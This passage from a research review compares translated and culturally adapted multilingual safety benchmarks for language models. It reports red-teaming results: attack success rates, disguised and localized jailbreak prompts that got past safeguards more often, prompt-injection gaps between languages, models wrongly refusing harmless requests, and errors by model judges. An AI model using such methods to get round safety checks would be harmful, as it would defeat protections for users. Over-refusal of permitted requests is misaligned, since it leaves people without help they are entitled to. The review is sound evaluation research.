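None of these examples is a clear case of *construct bias*, but a fixed set of prompts can't reveal harms that it leaves out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that the institutes discussed the harm categories together, but that Singapore built the scoring tools and Kenya's part was to rate and analyse the Swahili responses. When Kenya could write its own tasks for a later exercise, it chose fraud, phishing and impersonation. This choice shows which risks a local team wanted to add, but it does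 not prove that the earlier set missed something important, because AILuminate already covers some fraud.

### Comparison with survey practice

The table sets the exercise beside the steps of TRAPD and the checks that come before and after it.

| Survey practice | The joint exercise |
|---|---|
| Check that the construct and items suit each population | The institutes discussed harm categories but took the prompts from existing benchmarks. Raters found unsuitable prompts after the models had answered |
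| Two independent translations | One machine draft in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| Review and adjudication by a team | Mainly correction by a native speaker in those languages |
| Pretest with members of the target population | Repeated test runs in English, Japanese and Chinese, to see whether overall results were stable |
| Documentation | Written translation rules, rating guidelines and an account of each language |
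| Statistical tests of equivalence | None possible with two models |

Documentation was the strongest part, and without it outsiders could not analyse the failures. The pretest differed from a survey's because it relied on repeated runs, which show whether a model gives similar answers each time but not whether a prompt sounds like something a person would write. The Farsi prompts, for instance, were in formal language, while native speakers may chat with a model in a substantially different, informal style. A few cognitive interviews with Farsi speakers could have raised this issue before the test.

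The participants tested only two models, too few for the usual statistics. The studies of translated benchmarks described earlier used between 61 and 103 models or configurations. With so few, nobody can tell whether an unexpected answer comes from the prompt, the model or chance. The participants also based their reported results on a single run in each language.

### Beyond literal translation

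The participants concluded that it may help to move beyond literal translation, and that names, places and literary references may need adapting to the local context. The Canadian team was firmer and urged choosing prompts for future exercises with regional and cultural context in mind. The Korean team instead wanted prompts general enough that results would not depend too much on one country's culture. The Canadian proposal would have replaced "The Waste Land" with a local example, and the Korean one would have dropped the poem.

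The institutes tried some adaptation in their next exercise, which tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the Farsi team now spelled the names of people and places in Farsi script, as Farsi speakers commonly do, and had a second native speaker review the texts. Raters also received the judges' verdicts separately from their main rating sheet.

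The Hindi team replaced some local references. Kenya's tasks mentioned the telecoms company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa, which the team changed to Airtel and Airtel Money. It also changed some references to IBAN, an international format for bank account numbers, to UPI, an Indian payment system. The team admits that the substitutes were not always exact equivalents. An account number and a payment system work differently, so a fraud involving one may take different steps from a fraud involving the other. Rewriting a prompt can make it realistic without matching the original's difficulty. The same problem arises when a question about a two-litre bottle is changed to one about a 1.5-litre bottle.

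The two judges disagreed with human raters more than before, at rates of 15% to 36% for one and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The tasks were harder to judge and the models were different, so the increase does not mean that adaptation made matters worse. Seah and colleagues add that cultural adaptation was not comprehensive and that uneven translation quality made the safety results less reliable.

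AI companies have drawn similar lessons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and hacking risks, cites the ten-language exercise. It recommends validating model judges separately for each language and cultural context, and says that tests may need to be "adapted – not just translated". In the ten-language exercise, better translation alone would not have fixed the judge's errors in Japanese.

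### What translation made possible

Unlike separately written prompts, a translated set gives each response a counterpart in another language, so the participants could compare the two and ask why they differed. They attributed more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in what the model wrote, and the rest to differences between raters. The Korean count of 98 attacks against 29 also depends on such pairs, because if Korean and English testers had each written their own attacks, the Korean ones might just have been better.

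Pairs can also expose bad translations. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds innocent and affected the response. The error is hard to notice from the Malay prompt alone.

Translation is also fast. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its first findings from the ten languages about three months after its pilot exercise in November 2024. The network says a common format saves time, but its example comes from a separate cybersecurity test, in which the institutes agreed on their prompting methods beforehand. This example supports shared procedures more than literal translation, since teams can also agree on a format for adapted prompts.

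Such comparisons are more trustworthy when the gap between languages is large. A few faulty translations are unlikely to explain why prompt injections succeeded 37 points more often in Japanese than in English on one model. On the AnswerCarefully prompts, the judge rated the same model only about two points safer in Japanese than in English, and because the Japanese team used just 49 prompts, that difference amounts to about one response.

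## How culturally adapted safety benchmarks are built

Participants in the ten-language exercise concluded that adapting prompts to local context may help. A fuller report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), warns that equivalence between languages would be hard to achieve even if testers rewrote every prompt from scratch.

Benchmark builders have fitted prompts to a culture in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they take from an English source. Builders can translate an English prompt closely, translate it and substitute local details, write a new prompt around a local scenario, or start from local circumstances with no English source. Some benchmarks mix these methods. LinguaSafe, for example, combines translated, rewritten and locally written prompts in 12 languages, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues report in *LLM Safety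 Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

Two early benchmarks are at opposite ends of the range, one made of translated prompts and the other of prompts written by native speakers. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a set of translated prompts in ten languages that covers 14 kinds of safety problem. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aya red-teaming set, for which paid native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 prompts per language. The writers labelled a harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it and "local" if understanding it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. They labelled 34% of the prompts local.

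### Instructions for translators

The translators in the ten-language exercise had rules about what to leave unchanged, whereas *IndicSafe* asked its translators to make prompts culturally equivalent while preserving the intent, tone and harm of the English. They could flag a prompt as untranslatable but could not soften it. Reviewers then checked a sample of 50 to 100 prompts in each language and marked each "OK" or "REPLACE". The builders had problematic prompts retranslated or dropped them, but prompts outside the sample did not get this check.

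*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, has a translated part and a part that native speakers wrote about topics in their own countries. For the translated part, annotators had to edit every machine translation while keeping the English meaning, on the grounds that none was completely natural. This should remove stilted wording, but it also forces annotators to change translations that were already good. They also had to replace "he" and "she" with gender-neutral words, which conflicts with keeping the meaning if a prompt is about how someone treats women.

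### Substituting local details by machine

Replacing a foreign name with a local one is safe only if the name is incidental. *The Art of Asking* (2025), which covers training data in general rather than safety, includes written rules for a model that makes such replacements. The model should swap an incidental place for a local one with similar connotations, and replace idioms and holidays with well-known local equivalents, or paraphrase if there are none. But whether a place is incidental depends on the prompt's purpose, which the model has to infer from the text, as survey translators often do.

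At the chip company NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, automated the whole process. They turned an English safety dataset into versions in eight other languages, mainly to train guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The dataset also includes a test set. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model separates English examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A request for help with a burglary is general, while a request for a joke about an ethnic group is tied to a culture.
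2. Another model rewrites the culture-specific examples for the target culture, still in English, changing such things as names, places, food and festivals.
3. Four models label each rewritten example as safe or unsafe. If the majority's label differs from the original's, the example is dropped.
4. Google Translate translates the examples that remain.
5. The translation is translated back into English and a model labels the result. If this label differs from the label of the English text before translation, the example is dropped. A separate filter removes translations that a model rates as poor.

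Joshi and colleagues write that the method "does not require human input", which makes it easy to extend to more languages. Lemofouet and colleagues state in their review that native speakers validated the data, but the CultureGuard paper describes only a manual check of a small subset. GPT-4o rated the adaptations' quality at 3.74 out of 5 on average. Some examples were left unchanged or changed only superficially.

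The third step can remove the examples that make cultural adaptation necessary. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip is harmless in many countries, but Singapore bans e-cigarettes. If a model adapted this advice for Singapore and the four judges knew the law, the label would change from safe to unsafe and the filter would drop the example. The filter protects the dataset from faulty labels, but it also retains the source's standard for what is harmful.

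The back-translation filter has a different weakness. If a translation turned a request about one crime into a request about another, both requests would be unsafe, so the example would pass unless the quality rating caught the mistake. Joshi and colleagues accept this because they consider a wrong safety label worse for training than a small change in meaning. For a benchmark that compares languages, a changed meaning is a serious problem too.

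Adaptation slightly improved the resulting guard model, which averaged 82.78 out of 100 over eight tests, compared with 81.69 for a model trained on plain translations. The largest gains were 4.0 points on PolyGuardPrompts, which is partly translated, and 3.0 points on XSafety. On the locally written Aya prompts, where one might expect adaptation to help most, the gain was 1.1 points. The model trained on translations already scored 93.8 there, which left little room for improvement.

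A small average effect can hide larger differences between individual prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that putting local names into a fixed template hardly changes how often models fail but does change which requests they fail on.

### Keeping, modifying and removing items

Before changing any wording, a team can check whether each item belongs in the target version. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *KoBBQ*, which adapts BBQ, an American benchmark for social bias, for South Korea. Each BBQ item is a short story about two people from different groups, followed by a question about which of them did something. If the story does not contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown". A model that picks one of the people may be relying on a stereotype.

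Four of the authors, all native Koreans, discussed the American templates until they agreed on a class for each:

- *Simply transferred*: the stereotype also exists in Korea. A story about a grandparent who struggles with a taxi app stayed, but the Korean chain E-Mart replaced Walmart and a Korean taxi app replaced Uber.
- *Target modified*: the stereotype exists but concerns a different group. BBQ associates drug use with people of low social status, for example, while Koreans associate it with people of high status.
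- *Removed*: the item does not fit Korean culture, as with a story about gun-loving Americans.

The authors removed 48 American templates, and a professional translator revised machine translations of the ones they kept. The authors also wrote new templates about subjects such as regional origin and educational background, drawing on research, opinion surveys and news reports. The finished benchmark has 107 transferred, 42 modified and 119 new templates, so 44% of it has no American source.

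They then surveyed the Korean public to decide which items to drop. For each question, they asked 100 people, balanced by age and gender, which group a stereotype applied to in the common perception of Korean society. They dropped a template if more than half saw no stereotype or if the answers did not point clearly enough to one group. They also dropped stories that most people misunderstood. These checks cut the number of templates from 334 to 268.

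Of the templates the authors wrote themselves, those about political orientation did worst in the survey, and only 11 of 28 were kept. The authors were Korean and had published sources for these templates, so this is strong evidence for testing adapted items on members of the target population, even when local experts have written them.

Jin and colleagues also compared their adapted items with a machine translation of BBQ. When the story contained the answer, GPT-4 answered correctly on 95% of the transferred items in KoBBQ and 86% of the items in the machine translation. KoBBQ used both a human translator and local substitutions, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

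### Local hazards in English templates

KoBBQ starts from American content and changes it where necessary. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) takes the form of its prompts from an existing benchmark but their content from regional experts. It tests models that accept images. A typical prompt pairs the question "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. The question and the picture are both harmless, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral, so a clock is a bad gift. A response that recommends it is safe but culturally inappropriate, and Pluralis scores safety and appropriateness separately.

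Teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan chose hazards from local law, religion and customs. They wrote a prompt in English for each hazard, usually a question beginning "Should I", and added an image and an explanation of why it is a hazard in that culture. Native speakers from the region checked every pair of text and image. People then translated the prompts into local languages without machine translation, adjusting idioms and levels of politeness. The result is 6,448 prompts in eight languages, including English.

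Using one template makes the countries easier to compare, but people rarely phrase everything as "Should I do this?" So the Korean team translated its 300 English prompts directly into both polite and casual Korean, then rewrote 150 around realistic social situations with Korean vocabulary. Parrish and colleagues say the rewrites bring out the harm more naturally but make the Korean data less consistent with the rest.

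Three people rated each response in the human-rated sample. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Different people rated the two languages, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that judgments are harder in Korean. A contractor recruited the raters for English, while nine researchers on the project, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean responses.

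Raters can also agree closely because they come from a narrow group. Most Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese, but Singapore's raters worked in Malay and Tamil groups, with no Chinese group, so their ratings may be consistent without representing the country.

### Finding harms that have no English source

South Korea has a rental system called *jeonse*, in which a tenant pays the landlord a large lump-sum deposit and gets it back at the end of the lease. If the landlord has concealed earlier mortgages on the property, the tenant may lose the deposit. A translator working on an English prompt about rental fraud would have no reason to add this crime, because the prompt does not mention such deposits. Replacing the city and bank names with Korean ones would not add it either. For a benchmark to include *jeonse* fraud, someone has to know that it exists and consider it important enough to test.

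Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, designed a procedure for finding such harms in ten countries, using one language per country. The procedure uses five broad categories, such as criminal activities and political misinformation. Each category has five subcategories shared by all countries and five specific to the country, so each country has 25 of each kind.

For each category, a language model searches the web for local laws, social problems and documented cases, and proposes ten country-specific subcategories. Another model checks them, and the process repeats until seven have passed, up to three times. Two native speakers then rate the candidates independently, and the five with the best average rank go into the benchmark.

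Models write 16 requests for each subcategory in the local language, another model keeps the best four, and the two native speakers choose three of those. That gives 150 requests per country, and an automated step turns each one into three disguised prompts.

The resulting subcategories include *jeonse* fraud in South Korea, abuse of health insurance programmes in the United States and antiquities smuggling in Türkiye. The same English label can cover different harms. "Migrant worker abuse" appears for both South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but in South Korea it concerns a government permit scheme, largely for farm and factory workers, while in the Emirates it concerns a system that ties domestic workers to a sponsor. A prompt written for one country and translated for the other would miss much of the harm the label covers there.

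An item is rejected if either of the two native speakers says that it is unnatural, belongs elsewhere or is not a genuine harm. They agreed on 93% to 98% of these yes-or-no decisions, but only moderately on how specific an item was to their country. Because the procedure has to fill a fixed number of places, some weak items got through. Of the 1,500 selected requests, 35 had a specificity rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 from at least one annotator.

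The annotators apparently can't add a harm that the models missed. The benchmark is limited to what the web search finds, so annotators may never see a common local fraud that few people write about. The annotation guidelines cover the subcategories and the original requests but list no check of the 4,500 disguised prompts, although according to another part of the paper, annotators reviewed every final item.

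*BabelSafe* (2026) identifies local harms by extracting risk categories from 17 regional regulatory sources. Regulations are easy to cite but are unlikely to cover customs such as not giving clocks as gifts.

### Fluency and cultural knowledge

A second part of XL-SafetyBench tests whether models notice local sensitivities in ordinary requests. In a Turkish example, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw away bread, which is considered disrespectful in Türkiye. The model gets credit if it points this out.

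Ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when the request was short and only about the sensitive act, but 49.9% of the time when the same act was a detail in a larger task. All ten did worse on the larger tasks, and Grok-4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The embedded requests were also longer and framed differently, so the drop does not have a single cause. Still, it suggests that a quiz about customs will overestimate how often a model applies what it knows.

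Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for the languages of particular countries. Of these, 25 scored below 15% on the embedded requests, eight scored zero, and the best reached 30%. Many of the models were small, but size and general ability explain only part of the gap. On a Korean general knowledge test, the Korean model A.X-K1 scored 82.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.6%, but on the Korean cultural requests, A.X-K1 scored 7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75%. A model can therefore be good at a language and still miss what its speakers would find offensive. Survey researchers warn of a similar gap in human translators, though results for models are not evidence about people.

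Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because each country has only one language, so the design can't separate the effects of country and language. The ten leading models averaged 69.5% on the American requests and 37.7% on the Indian ones, which were in Hindi. The models might know less about Indian customs or understand Hindi less well. In a side experiment, giving them English versions for seven countries, including India, changed the scores by at most 6.3 points, so the language of the request probably explains only a small part of this gap. But the Indian requests may also be harder. The countries have no cultural requests in common, even within the harm subcategories they share, so there are no anchor items for comparing difficulty. Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

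### Who writes, selects and rejects

| | Who writes | Who selects | Who can reject | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | Language models and Google Translate, from English examples | A language model | Language models, through safety labels and quality ratings | The dataset and the instructions given to the models |
| KoBBQ | The authors of BBQ, a professional translator and the Korean authors | Four Korean authors | The same authors and the Korean public | The class of each template, the survey results and the test code |
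| Pluralis | Regional teams and human translators | Regional teams | Regional native speakers | The reason for each hazard, the raters' backgrounds and their agreement |
| XL-SafetyBench | Language models, some with web search | Two native speakers per country | Language models and either native speaker | The annotation guidelines, the annotators' agreement and all country-specific subcategories |

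Only KoBBQ tested its items on the general public. XL-SafetyBench required its native speakers to have lived in the country for at least 15 years, to hold a degree and to know a relevant field such as law, linguistics or AI safety. These requirements cover most of the ITC's definition of an expert, but not knowledge of how tests work. XL-SafetyBench also used two people per country, so a custom that both happen to follow can look more widespread than it is.

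The explanations in Pluralis resemble the notes that survey teams keep on their adaptations. A later reviewer can use the explanations to check whether a translation has kept the hazard. Commercial interests can limit how much of this documentation is published. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark with prompts localised for South Korea, publishes only a summary of its writing and localisation guidelines because the full instructions contain proprietary procedures.

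Few people who test models for harmful behaviour seem to get outside help with these decisions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners. Some described how law, language and culture made harm difficult to judge, but none reported working with experts from outside computer science on this testing.

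## Experiments comparing translated and adapted safety prompts

KoBBQ, Pluralis and XL-SafetyBench test different harms in different languages, so comparing their scores cannot show the effect of adaptation. A better test is to write two versions of the same harmful request in one language, one closely translated and one adapted with local details, and compare how models respond. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for African languages in *TukaBench*. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) focused on what happens inside the models. *ROK-FORTRESS* and *How I Aligned Your Model* also contain such pairs.

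| | Languages | Models | Requests in both forms | Who adapted them | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | English and seven African languages | 16 | 100 | Native speakers | One model judge |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | English and Korean | 14 | 670 | Native Korean speakers | Three model judges, with a checklist for each prompt |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Up to 58 besides English | 7 in the main comparison | Drawn from 700 English requests | A language model | One model judge |
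| Oppong and colleagues | Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili | 4 | Drawn mainly from the English Do-Not-Answer dataset | Native speakers among the authors | Internal states and the probability of a refusal |

### Adapted prompts in African languages

Akinode and colleagues made two translated versions of JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in English. Translators kept the Western setting in one version. For the other, two native speakers first moved the English requests to African settings, and translators then adjusted details, such as replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in Swahili. People in Nigeria also wrote 343 new prompts in English, which translators adapted for each language.

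GPT-4.1 labelled each response as unsafe, a refusal or a *deflection*. A deflection neither refuses nor gives the harmful help, often because the model has misunderstood the prompt. The table averages the results for the nine models that the paper breaks down by language. It leaves out isiXhosa because one of the nine models did not complete it.

| Prompts | Unsafe in English | Deflected in English | Unsafe in six African languages | Deflected in six African languages |
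|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, closely translated | 5.8% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
| The same requests, adapted | 17.0% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| New prompts from Nigeria | 22.5% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 23.0% |

Adaptation raised the attack success rate in the African languages by about 5 points on average, with increases for eight of the nine models. Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only by translation underestimate the risk.

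But adaptation raised the rate by 11 points in English, more than twice as much, so the effect doesn't depend on the African languages. The cause could still be cultural, if developers have trained models less thoroughly to refuse harms set in Africa. The adapted requests could also succeed more often because they are new to the models. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and models may have learned to refuse its requests or close copies of them, in which case any rewriting would raise the rate.

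The adapted requests also contain more detail than the originals, which have few names. Akinode and colleagues say that the adapted versions are "not directly equivalent to their source". For example, one item about cheating in online exams became an item about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. This rewrite changed who is cheating and replaced a request for a guide with a request for a description. A third version with just as many new Western details would have shown how much of the increase comes from rewriting alone.

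The new prompts are even harder to compare with the translated ones because the researchers removed new prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. The remaining set was therefore chosen partly for its difficulty.

The estimated safety gap between languages also depends on the prompts. With the translated requests, models were 9.5 points less safe in the African languages than in English. With the adapted requests the gap was 3.5 points, and with the new prompts models were slightly less safe in English.

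### Korean language and Korean settings

*ROK-FORTRESS* covers weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Its 670 requests about particular places or institutions each have four versions, which pair English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. Another 565 requests mention nothing local and have only two versions, one in each language. Responses are scored from 0 to 100, with refusals scoring 0 and other responses scored on the number and seriousness of the harmful elements they contain.

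Switching from English to Korean lowered the score for the requests without local content by about 10 points on average, and 12 of the 14 models scored lower. Moving the setting to Korea lowered the score by about 4 points. In English, all 14 models scored lower when the setting was Korean.

The researchers did not expect this, because earlier studies had often found that translating a harmful prompt out of English weakens a model's safeguards. One explanation is that the models were more cautious in Korean generally, since they also refused harmless requests more often, in some cases about twice as often.

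Another possible explanation is that the prompts' wording suited English and American settings in particular. The writers had disguised the requests and refined the disguises by trying them on models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. To test this explanation, the team removed the disguises and sent short, plain requests. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but this average combines two opposite results. The five closed models, which cannot be downloaded, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five openly available models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often.

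Korean does seem to make the closed models more cautious, but the earlier fall for the open models probably occurred because the disguises worked less well after translation.

Researchers can also use the four versions of a request to check whether language and setting affect the score independently. For most models, they roughly did. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching the language to Korean lowered the score by 7 to 8 points more in the American setting than in the Korean one. Translated American prompts would therefore have exaggerated how much safer these two models are in Korean when the request is about Korea.

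### Changing only the local details

*How I Aligned Your Model* changes less of each prompt. A language model turned English requests from the benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuardMix into templates with gaps, translated the templates, and filled the gaps with either generic or local terms. It could also rephrase the text around a local term. The table gives attack success rates, averaged across languages, for five of the seven models in the main comparison.

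| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Adapted prompts were usually less successful than translated ones. Apertus-8B was an exception on HarmBench but not on WildGuardMix, so whether adaptation raises or lowers the success rate depends on the source requests as well as the model. Qwen3.5-27B refused so reliably that adaptation could make almost no difference.

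The researchers then changed only the terms in the gaps, using two models and twelve languages. Local terms raised the success rate from 11.2% to 13.1% for Apertus-8B and lowered it from 14.0% to 13.3% for Olmo. The totals were similar, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind of term succeeded with both.

*How I Aligned Your Model* treats this as evidence that local terms expose failures that translation misses. That may be right, but models often answer one version of a template safely and another unsafely even when both use generic terms. Attributing the difference to culture would require knowing how much the failures overlap between two sets of generic terms.

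Oppong and colleagues found even less difference between the two kinds of prompt. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it finished reading a prompt. Subtracting the average state for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a *refusal direction*, which earlier research had linked to refusing. They calculated the same difference for each African language, and then measured how much of the English direction it contained:

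retained share = (African difference · English direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% would mean harmful prompts in the African language move the model as far along the refusal direction as harmful English prompts do.

In the three models with detailed results, the share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localized ones. Within each language, the differences for literal and localized prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same. The average probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones.

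Adaptation can hardly lower a refusal rate that is already near zero. These results suggest that the language itself was the main obstacle for small models, but they provide little evidence about models that usually refuse harmful requests in Swahili. The internal measurements are averages, which could hide large differences between individual prompts. A model may also refuse in words that the researchers did not count as refusals.

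### Why the results differ

*CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the aim of an English prompt but replaces its content with material from local culture and law. The resulting Korean prompts exposed more failures than direct translations did, the opposite of the result in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The amount of rewriting may explain much of this difference. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* used the same method for Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer, with 500 translated and 500 adapted prompts per language. Adaptation raised the attack success rate for each of four small open models in every language, by 9.3 points on average.

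The adapters in the African study also added much new detail. The effects were small or negative where researchers mainly replaced names or institutions, as in *ROK-FORTRESS* and the fixed templates. This pattern is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

Whether people or language models wrote the adaptations explains less of the difference in results. People adapted the prompts in both the African and the Korean study, but the two studies had opposite results. The results of Kim and colleagues and the template study also disagree, although both used prompts written by language models.

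Adaptation also had a smaller effect on newer models. In the African languages, it raised the rate by 13 points for GPT-4o and by 9 points for its successor, GPT-5.2. It raised the rate by 6 points for Grok-3 but did not raise it for Grok-4.3. Studies that use older or smaller models are therefore likely to find larger effects.

A model that doesn't understand a prompt can also appear safe, as happened with some Telugu responses in the ten-language exercise. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label five models' responses to 50 prompts. The raters judged a smaller share of responses unsafe in Amharic (21.6%) than in Swahili (29.2%), but 63.2% of the Amharic responses were deflections, compared with 9.2% of the Swahili ones. Among the responses that either refused or complied, 59% were unsafe in Amharic and 32% in Swahili.

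A deflection doesn't always mean that the model failed to understand the request. GPT-4.1's instructions defined a deflection as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive response, which can include a cautious partial answer. Models also deflected harmless requests, about 13% of them in English and 28% in the African languages. Adaptation doubled the share of deflections in the African languages, but the reason isn't fully clear because the study didn't include adapted versions of its harmless requests.

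Errors by model judges, like those in the same exercise, can create a difference between translated and adapted prompts or hide one. In the African study, GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 80% of labels in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. If a judge is equally unreliable with both kinds of prompt, the comparison may still be roughly right. But if 20% of responses to each kind are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of these for translated prompts and 70% for adapted ones, the measured rates will be 18% and 14%, and adaptation will seem to make the model safer.

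The *ROK-FORTRESS* team checked whether its judges were less accurate in Korean. The panel that did best on the original English prompts was much less accurate on the fully Korean versions, so the team chose a panel that performed fairly well on all four versions. Human ratings of 97 tasks also gave lower scores in Korean for all five models checked, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Korean result.

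A local detail can also change how serious a request is. *How I Aligned Your Model* acknowledges that naming a real extremist group may make a prompt more severe than the English original. A model that refuses the localized version may be reacting to the severity rather than the culture. The Ugandan exam item may have become less severe, since describing how schools cheat seems less harmful than explaining how to cheat.

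### What a higher attack success rate means

Akinode et al. and Kim et al. both treat a higher attack success rate as a sign that adapted prompts reveal more. It can be, but the rate also rises when the requests are harder for models to refuse or when evaluators count harmless answers as unsafe. A higher rate alone therefore does not show that the adapted prompts are a better test of safety.

Which version is better depends partly on its use. The translated and adapted African prompts produce similar rankings of the nine models, with a rank correlation of 0.83, though GPT-5.2 drops from safest to fourth. Neither set's results can be used to estimate how often people in Nigeria or Ethiopia receive harmful help, because neither set is a sample of what people there ask.

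The better argument for adapted prompts is that their content may suit the country better. People who know the country can judge whether the harms occur there, whether a resident might plausibly make the request, and how much damage an answer could do. If the adapted prompts do better on these points, they are the better measure of safety in that country even when the attack success rate falls, as it did in Korea.

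### Isolating the effect of culture

An experiment on the effect of culture needs the four combinations of language and setting used in *ROK-FORTRESS*. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses only two. It translated 363 English scenarios into Mexican Spanish and left them unadapted so that any difference would come from the language. This is a sound way to study language, but it doesn't measure the effect of setting.

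The adapters should also rewrite the version that keeps the original setting, giving it as many new names and details as the local version, so that any effect of novelty or extra detail applies to both. Half of the requests should originate in the target country and be adapted for the United States, because otherwise all the disguises will have been refined in English. This resembles decentering, in which neither language has priority.

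Before testing any model, researchers should have people who know both countries rate each version of the prompts for severity, clarity and plausibility, without telling them the study's purpose. The researchers can then drop or repair pairs whose ratings differ. Each version also needs a harmless counterpart to show whether the model interprets the setting correctly and whether it refuses every prompt that mentions it.

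Native speakers should score the responses, or at least enough of them to measure the judge's errors separately in each of the four combinations. The analysis should compare the versions request by request, as tests for differential item functioning do, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Such an experiment needs many requests. Suppose that, for one model in one language, 15% of requests succeed only in the adapted version and 10% succeed only in the translated one. The attack success rates differ by 5 points, and researchers need about 780 requests for an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual significance level. With 100 requests, as in the African study, a 5-point difference for one model in one language could easily be chance.

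Even this design can cover only requests that make sense in both countries. It cannot cover *jeonse* fraud, which XL-SafetyBench includes, because the crime has no American counterpart.

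## How far survey practice carries over to multilingual safety work

The argument for treating multilingual safety testing as adaptation has three premises:

1. A safety benchmark is a measuring instrument.
2. An instrument can lose equivalence even when the translators make no mistakes.
3. Finding and repairing the loss takes knowledge of the culture, the subject matter and measurement.

If all three premises are true, teams should plan, staff and document the work as adaptation, because fluency in the target language isn't enough. The objections to the first two mostly limit where those premises apply. A newer objection to the third is that language models may now be able to do the work themselves.

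### Benchmarks as instruments

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the first premise. They compare concepts such as "demeaning text" to social science concepts such as "democracy" and "ideology", which are also abstract and disputed. They count classifiers, scoring rules and annotation guidelines as instruments, and want researchers to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. A new language and country would be such a context.

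One reply to the objection that testing AI isn't social science is that people use these systems for "human" tasks, so the concepts being tested are tied to society. This is more convincing for demeaning jokes, since what counts as demeaning depends on the society, than for programs that steal passwords. A test for password-stealing programs is still a measurement instrument, but it requires less cultural knowledge.

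Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the same reasoning to attack success rates. They argue that comparing two rates is sound if both accurately estimate quantities worth comparing. As an example of failure, they examined ten English prompts that an earlier study had used to represent banned political activities. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Perfect translations would have the same fault in every language, so comparing them with the English prompts would not reveal it.

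They also show that a model judge can distort a comparison even if its overall accuracy is the same for both sides. Their example compares two AI systems, but the arithmetic also applies to one system in two languages. Suppose half of the responses in each language are unsafe, and the judge is right 80% of the time in each.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses the judge catches | 90% | 76% |
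| Safe responses it wrongly calls unsafe | 30% | 16% |
| Measured attack success rate | 60% | 46% |

The model seems much safer in the second language only because the judge makes different mistakes there. A team that validates its judge in each language therefore has to report the rates of false positives and false negatives, not just overall accuracy.

### The respondent is a model

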